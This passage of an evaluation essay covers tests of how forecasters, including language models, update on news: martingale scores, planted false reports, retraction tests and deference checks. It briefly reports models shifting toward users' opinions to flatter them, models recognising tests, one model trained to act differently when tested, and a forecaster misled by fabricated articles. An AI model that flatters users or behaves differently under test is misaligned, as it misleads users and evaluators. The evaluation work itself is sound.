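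Elliott and colleagues applied their method to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom forecast too low on average. When they assumed that forecasting too high was as bad as forecasting too low, they rejected rationality for 29 forecasters at the 5% level. When they allowed one error to be worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, roughly what chance alone would produce, and a modest difference between the two errors was enough for this.

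One objection is that a flexible loss function can make almost any bias look rational. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that their test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so passing it is weak evidence of rationality. They also show that asymmetric losses can offset the effects of using information poorly, which lets an irrational forecaster pass the standard test. According to *Testable implications of forecast optimality*, forecasts can be tested when the loss function is unknown, but only under stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

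This objection matters less for many automated forecasters, because a developer chose how to penalise their errors. If a model was fitted to minimise squared errors, which penalises over- and under-forecasts equally, nobody can defend its bias by arguing that one is worse than the other. A language model has no such stated loss function, so its user should ask for a median or a probability and decide how to weigh over- and under-forecasts before looking at the errors.

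### Whether revisions go far enough

Many forecasters update the same forecast several times before the outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a test that uses these revisions to predict the remaining error:

outcome − new forecast = c + k × (new forecast − old forecast)

The revisions were too small if k is positive, because outcomes tended to lie further in the same direction, and too large if k is negative. Suppose a company raises its forecast from 100 to 104 when the evidence warrants 110. The remaining error averages 6 after a revision of 4, so k is 6 / 4, or 1.5. The company made 1 / (1 + k), or 40%, of the warranted revision.

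Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence that professional forecasters and others absorb information slowly, but the result depends on whether the test uses individual forecasts or their average. Suppose many forecasters expect demand of 100, and each receives a separate report with independent errors and should move halfway toward it. If demand will be 120, the reports average 120 and the revised forecasts average 110. The average forecast has risen by 10 and is still 10 too low, so its k is 1, even though every forecaster has responded correctly and has an individual k of 0.

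Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that, in real forecasts, individual forecasters typically overreacted to news, while the average forecast underreacted.

A language-model system that averages several agents could produce the same contrast. If the agents read different articles, their average can move too little even when each agent is right. Moving the average away from 0.5, as the AIA Forecaster does, helps correct this. If the agents all read the same article, averaging doesn't cause this kind of underreaction, and pushing the average further from 0.5 could make an overreaction worse.

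### Why rational forecasts don't drift

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a factory closure at 60% and expects to raise it to 70% next week. If it has good reason to expect this, it should forecast 70% now. A rational forecast may change by a large amount, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from information the forecaster already has. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

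*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this rule into a test of how much forecasts move. It measures the uncertainty of a probability p as p × (1 − p), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, so forecasts that start at 50% should have an average total movement of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

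Suppose one report arrives before the outcome, and it rightly moves the forecast from 50% to either 75% or 25%.

| Path of the forecast | Probability | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 3/8 | 0.125 |
| 50%, 75%, 0% | 1/8 | 0.625 |
| 50%, 25%, 0% | 3/8 | 0.125 |
| 50%, 25%, 100% | 1/8 | 0.625 |

The average is 0.25. If the forecaster overreacted and moved to 90% or 10%, the average would be 0.37. If it underreacted and moved only to 60% or 40%, the average would be 0.22, which is much harder to distinguish from 0.25. In this example, no amount of underreaction can bring the average below about 0.219. A forecaster that ignores the report and waits for the outcome scores exactly 0.25.

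Augenblick and Rabin themselves note that someone who ignores a signal behaves like a rational person who never received it, so the test is better at detecting forecasters that move too much than those that move too little. A single record can also show too much movement but never too little, because a very small total can easily arise when the evidence comes in many tiny pieces. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, and a tighter calculation lowers that threshold to about 2.07.

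Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test on a set of records only if their total movement is at least 3. A rational forecaster would be expected to reach that after about 12 resolved questions with forecasts that start at 50%, or 34 with forecasts that start at 10%.

Researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty warranted. A computer program's estimates of the chances of winning baseball games moved slightly too little, and prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

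A forecaster whose updates are about the right size on average can still be making two opposite errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this pattern would overreact to rumours and underreact to legal filings, so testers should examine its responses to weak and strong evidence separately.

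### Results for language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' beliefs drift as they reason. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. He and colleagues then fitted:

change in belief = m × starting belief + constant

The slope m is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They tested six models with three prompts on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive.

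The average score for forecasting was 0.037 per step, lower than for the other two tasks. At that rate, a belief that starts at 90% gains about three percentage points per step relative to one that starts at 10%. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the forecasting scores differed reliably from zero.

A positive score can come from reasoning that improves the forecast. If a model first gives 60% to events that happen 85% of the time, as Alur and colleagues found, reasoning that moves the forecast to 85% raises the score and makes the forecast more accurate. A study by He and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which is evidence against that explanation for the models it tested. But those models were weak forecasters, with Brier scores near 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The study also tested only the models' own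 reasoning, so it can't show whether they respond too little to news.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how models' forecasts respond to news. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item, drawn from the forecasting website Metaculus and a news search. For questions with at least 100 human forecasts, they compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average forecast of Metaculus users.

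The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the models responded far too little to the news. The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the human forecast, or stayed the same when the human forecast did, in only 35% of cases. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same, the best result rose to 49%. The two larger reasoning models agreed with the human forecast less often when the researchers gave them every news item so far, not just the latest.

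Part of this apparent caution may come from the study's design. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report a change from 62% to 65%, but the researchers counted even the smallest human change as a movement. The human forecasters may also have reacted to news that was not available to the models. Human forecasts are also an imperfect standard, because the average of many people's forecasts can underreact even if each person is rational.

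A different problem affects any test that measures beliefs with random error. If a judge happens to rate a model's starting belief too high, the next change will look too low by the same amount. Across many measurements, this creates a negative slope, so a rational forecaster appears to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct the Martingale Score by bringing in the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error has nothing to do with the errors in the change:

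corrected m = cov(change, earlier belief) / cov(starting belief, earlier belief)

They tested the correction on simulated rational agents whose beliefs they measured with noise. The uncorrected score was −0.035, which would wrongly indicate overreaction, and the corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that measurement errors are independent from step to step, which is false if a judge repeatedly misreads a model in the same way.

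Akke and colleagues then measured the beliefs of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose chemical and biological experiments. Even after the correction, the models overreacted to new results. This doesn't contradict the results of He and colleagues, whose models received no new data while reasoning. Noise should also have lowered He and colleagues' positive scores, so the true entrenchment may have been greater than they measured.

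Measurement noise also inflates Augenblick and Rabin's measure, by twice the error variance at each update. With a typical error of five percentage points, 30 daily updates add about 0.15 to the total. A question that starts at 10% should produce a total of only 0.09, so the noise could easily hide an underreaction. Noise from a judge's misreadings should be subtracted, because it doesn't reflect the forecaster's behavior. But if the forecaster itself gives different answers each time it runs, the test should include that variation, because users act on it.

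### When the record misleads

Most records contain too few resolved questions to detect moderate caution. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 megawatts for a company's forecasts and 10 megawatts for its remaining errors. The standard error of the regression slope is then about 2 / √n, so it takes around 256 independent forecasts to distinguish a slope of 1.25 from 1. That is less than a year of daily forecasts but more than 21 years of monthly ones.

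Over such long periods, a source may change how much it inflates. If a distributor adds 20 megawatts for the first half of a year and then stops, a company that subtracts 10 throughout will forecast too high at first and too low afterwards, and its average error for the year can be zero. Splitting the record at the date of the change would reveal both errors, but each half would contain fewer forecasts.

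False reports may also be so rare that they hardly affect a regression. A record with no false reports can't show how the forecaster would treat one, which is a reason to test the forecaster on deliberately altered data.

The test can give the opposite result if the outcomes come from the same source as the false data. Suppose a distributor inflates both its reports and its official demand records by 20%. A company that correctly forecasts 100 will see 120 recorded. Its regression will have a slope of 1.2, as if it were too cautious, while a company that believes every inflated report will appear perfect. An independent meter would be needed to tell which forecasts were right. The Paris temperature bets had the same weakness, since a forecaster that correctly estimated the real temperature could still have lost.

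## Testing a forecaster by changing its data on purpose

A company whose forecaster has never received a false report can write one and see how the forecaster responds. The company then knows which reports are true and doesn't have to trust outcome figures that a distributor may also have inflated.

### Four versions of the same question

The tester runs each question on four versions of the data:

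1. Clean: the usual data, with nothing added.
2. Neutral: the same data plus a report with no bearing on the question, such as the distributor's choice of a new finance director.
3. Genuine: the same data plus a true and relevant new report.
4. False: the same data plus a false report.

The reports added in each run should match in length, date and position. The run with neutral reports shows how far the forecast moves just because text was added. Without that run, a forecaster that treats any article on the subject as strong evidence, as Lu and Zhang suspect theirs did, could seem to be responding to the reports' content.

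Questions with known outcomes are the easiest to use, but a language model may have learned the answers in training. Zhang and Stadie checked for this by asking each model about 20 dated events from 2026. Every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

The genuine and false reports also need to be equally important, which they were not in Zhang and Stadie's experiments. A tester could pair a real announcement of a factory closure with an invented one about a similar factory.

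The tester should run each version many times, because forecasts can vary at random. Suppose identical runs of a demand forecaster vary with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4.2 megawatts, but averaging 20 runs of each version cuts this to about 0.95. The tester should also keep the sign of each difference, because the average absolute difference between single runs would be 3.4 megawatts even if the report had no effect.

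Finally, the tester should vary the size of the claim and the reliability of its source separately, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. In ordinary news, the largest claims may come mostly from the least reliable sources, and then nobody can tell whether a forecaster is reacting to the claim's size or to its source.

### Response curves and selectivity

A response curve plots how far the forecast moves against the size of the report, for one source. The tester subtracts the neutral run from every point:

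response = forecast with the report − forecast with the neutral report

selectivity = average response to genuine reports − average response to false reports

If the reports differ in size, the tester should first convert each response into a weight by dividing it by the gap between the prior forecast and the report.

The electricity company from the earlier example expects demand of 100 megawatts, and 80% of its distributor's reports are honest. Here the reports of 110 and 120 megawatts are genuine, the report of 140 is false, and the neutral report does not change the forecast. The table compares the forecast changes that the reports justify, in megawatts, with the changes that two simple forecasters make.

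| Report | Warranted move | Always a tenth of the gap | Always half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (genuine) | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 120 (genuine) | 8.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 140 (false) | 3.4 | 4 | 20 |

The forecaster that moves a tenth of the gap responds almost perfectly to the false report, but it makes only about a quarter of the warranted move on the genuine ones. Testing it on the false report alone would miss this flaw. Over all the reports this distributor sends, its mean squared error is about 92, compared with 100 for ignoring every report and about 66 for following the standard, so it misses most of the error reduction the reports make possible.

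The forecaster that moves half the gap does well on the genuine reports but badly on the false one. Its mean squared error is about 227, much higher than if it had ignored the distributor.

Selectivity, measured in weights, is 0.34 for the standard and zero for both simple forecasters, which give every report the same weight. The score therefore shows that neither simple forecaster discounts selectively, but the response curve is needed to show that one is too cautious and the other too trusting.

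Higher selectivity isn't always better, either. If the false report had also been 120 and had come from the same distributor, nothing would distinguish it from the genuine one. The warranted move would be 8.1 for both, so the right selectivity would be zero. A forecaster's selectivity should therefore match the standard's on the same set of reports.

### Lowering the reliability of the source

The tester can also hold the report at 120 and vary how often the distributor reports honestly. The standard then gives a second response curve, with a prediction interval to check at each point.

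| Share of reports that are honest | Warranted forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110.0 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 108.1 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 105.1 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 102.1 | 10.3 |
| 0% | 100.0 | 10.0 |

The interval should widen as the distributor becomes less reliable, up to the point where the report is nearly worthless. It should not widen after a neutral report, and it should narrow after a reliable one. A forecaster that widens its interval whenever it receives new data fails this check, even though each wide interval looks prudent by itself.

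Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models this way on estimates of lengths, positions and distances from text and images. The researchers treated each answer as a weighted average of the true value and a prior expectation, then made changes that should have shifted weight towards the prior, such as blurring the image. A model gained a point if its weight on the prior rose and lost one if it fell. If that weight passed 0.9, the model scored zero because it was ignoring an input that still held information.

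Unlike most robustness tests, this scoring doesn't reward a model for distrusting all its data. But it checks only the direction of the shift, so a model that barely adjusts scores as well as one that adjusts by the right amount. Many of the models gave a blurred image less weight when comparing line lengths. GPT-5 Mini measured maze distances almost perfectly from text, but when it had both text and an image, it gave the less accurate image too much weight.

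Studies of model confidence have mostly looked at single answers instead of forecast intervals. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model became less confident when information was missing, but conflicting information had no detectable effect on its confidence. That resembles what Zhang and Stadie found when they planted two contradictory articles. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared answers given with no context, correct context and misleading context, and found that misleading context can leave models confident in wrong answers.

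Training may help. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) fine-tuned models so that their confidence matched how often they answered correctly given the evidence they had. After training, the models' confidence responded to which evidence was present as well as how much. It is an open question whether this carries over to a forecaster reading false news.

### Tests against the model's own probabilities

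Often nobody knows how reliable a source is. The tester can then ask a narrower question, which is whether the forecast follows from the model's own beliefs. If a model gives a factory a 10% chance of closing, and considers a certain report 60% likely if the factory is closing and 5% likely if it isn't, Bayes' rule gives:

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 57%

A model that forecasts 30% after reading the report has moved too little by its own figures.

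Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took these figures from the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text. In one example, the speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They compared two quantities:

expected change = log(probability of the evidence given Austen / probability given Shakespeare)

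actual change = log-odds of Austen after the evidence − log-odds before

Across 6,460 such comparisons, forecasts moved in the expected direction 64% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. The slope of actual on expected change was only 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 1 for a perfect updater. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should raise a forecast from 10% to 50% raises it to about 24%.

I would not read that as proof of excessive caution.

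The probability a model assigns to a phrase is a rough measure of its belief, and random error in the expected changes would flatten the slope even for a model that updated perfectly. Imran and colleagues tested only models with up to about 15 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most of the larger models they tested had slopes closer to 1.

### Separating evidence from deference

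A model may move towards a user's opinion to flatter the user, or because the opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by asking for the same probability in three conditions: with the evidence alone, with a named stranger's opinion added, and with the opinion attributed to the user instead. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable.

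The table shows the average change in log-odds towards the opinion. The changes don't add up exactly for every model.

| Model | Evidence alone to stranger's opinion | Stranger's opinion to user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when a stranger replaced the user, so a simple before-and-after test would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to deference to the user. Nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's shift depended on the user, and a change of 0.62 in log-odds is enough to move a forecast from 50% to 65%. Even the part that depends on the user could be partly rational if users tend to know more than strangers about what they ask.

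Atwell and colleagues also compared each forecast with the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. With the evidence alone, the typical gap was already 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's typical error by 9.7 points when the model had moved too far and reduced it by 10.4 points when it had moved too little, so the overall error hardly changed. This pattern is almost guaranteed by arithmetic, since an upward push improves a forecast that is too low and worsens one that is too high, but it shows how deference can mask excessive caution when errors are averaged.

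Training a small Llama model on its most consistent answers cut the extra shift towards users from 1.16 to 0.12, but its shift towards strangers rose from about zero to 0.66. This rise could be measured only because the test included a stranger.

All these tests have a serious limit, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still give bad data too much weight. If it rates an invented news site as almost never wrong, its own figures will justify a huge change in its forecast. Asking a model for these figures can also change its forecast. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, described two hospital workers, one of whom had performed surgery, and asked which was the doctor. All 210 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's final answers were 100% when it had to state the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it stated them last.

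Separate conversations avoid that problem but make consistency harder, so Filbry and colleagues tested both arrangements.

Varying the starting forecast is also useful. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right 90% of the time should move a forecast from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%, which is the same change in log-odds. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found in arithmetic tests that nine models gave their own prior log-odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. At a weight of 0.4, the same source would move a forecast from 10% to 79%.

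### Taking the report back

A retraction test adds the false report, records the new forecast, then withdraws the report and asks again. The share of the effect that remains is:

remaining effect = (forecast after retraction − clean forecast) / (forecast after false report − clean forecast)

If a story raises a forecast from 10% to 50% and a correction lowers it only to 20%, a quarter of the story's effect remains. None should remain if the publisher admits to inventing the story. A company's denial is weaker evidence, since companies also deny true stories. If they deny 95% of false closure reports and 40% of true ones, a denial should lower a 50% forecast only to about 30%.

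People are known to be bad at disregarding information after learning it is false. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read that the victims of a bus accident were elderly, then learned that this was false. The false detail still affected how they interpreted the accident, but less so when the correction said who the victims really were. Someone testing a forecaster should therefore try retractions with and without the correct information.

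Language models can make the opposite mistake and change an answer that should stay the same. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. They then withdrew the priority. Sometimes the candidate who lost priority also had the highest score, so the answer should not have changed. The models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Having the models reason briefly in writing raised the second figure to 74.5%, while telling them to review the remaining evidence helped little.

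A retraction test needs a case in which other good evidence still supports the forecast. Otherwise, a model that abandons its forecast whenever it reads the word "withdraw" would get a perfect score. In two sets of logic problems, the models did worse when the answer should have stayed the same than when it should have changed. But when they had to track a sequence of events, they got 64.5% right when the answer should have stayed the same and 56.4% when it should have changed. All these tasks asked for a choice between fixed answers, so they don't show how far a probability would move back toward its earlier value after a retraction.

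Forecasters that keep notes between sessions may also receive a correction long after the original report. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 situations in which new evidence makes an old memory invalid. The best model scored 55.2%, and models often retrieved the updated evidence without acting on it.

### Objections to these tests

The main objection is that testers must assume how reliable the sources are to calculate how far the forecast should move. One answer is to work backwards and report how reliable the sources would have to be to justify the actual movement. Lu and Zhang's forecaster gave a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, then 95% after reading five fabricated articles. This change multiplies the odds by about 108. Five independent sources would justify it if each were right about 72% of the time, but if the articles all repeated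 one source, that source would have to be right 99% of the time. Readers can then decide which assumption is reasonable.

The tester can also generate reports from past demand figures, make a known share of them false, and tell the forecaster what that share is. This gives an exact standard for judging the forecaster's response, but only for the artificial source. Yuan and colleagues used changes in human forecasts as their standard, so they did not have to assume how reliable the source was, but people may misjudge a source too.

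Another worry is that models may notice they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often can tell. How much this affects their behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

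If a forecaster discounts every report, testers can detect the problem from its weak response to genuine ones. The problem is harder to detect when only the false reports look artificial, because the forecaster may then discount only those. Rewriting both kinds with the same program would reduce that difference, and keeping false reports as rare as they are in normal use would make the model less likely to treat reports as suspect.

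Repeated runs are needed even when a model explains its forecast, because the explanation may not show what produced the forecast. Kawada and Kellis found that, in logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to change its answer, its stated verdict could change afterwards to match.

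A tester can still use a model's explanation to choose what to test next. If the stated reason for relying on a report is that it came from a major news agency, the tester can attribute the same report to an unknown website and run the question again. If the forecast doesn't change, the agency's name wasn't the reason.
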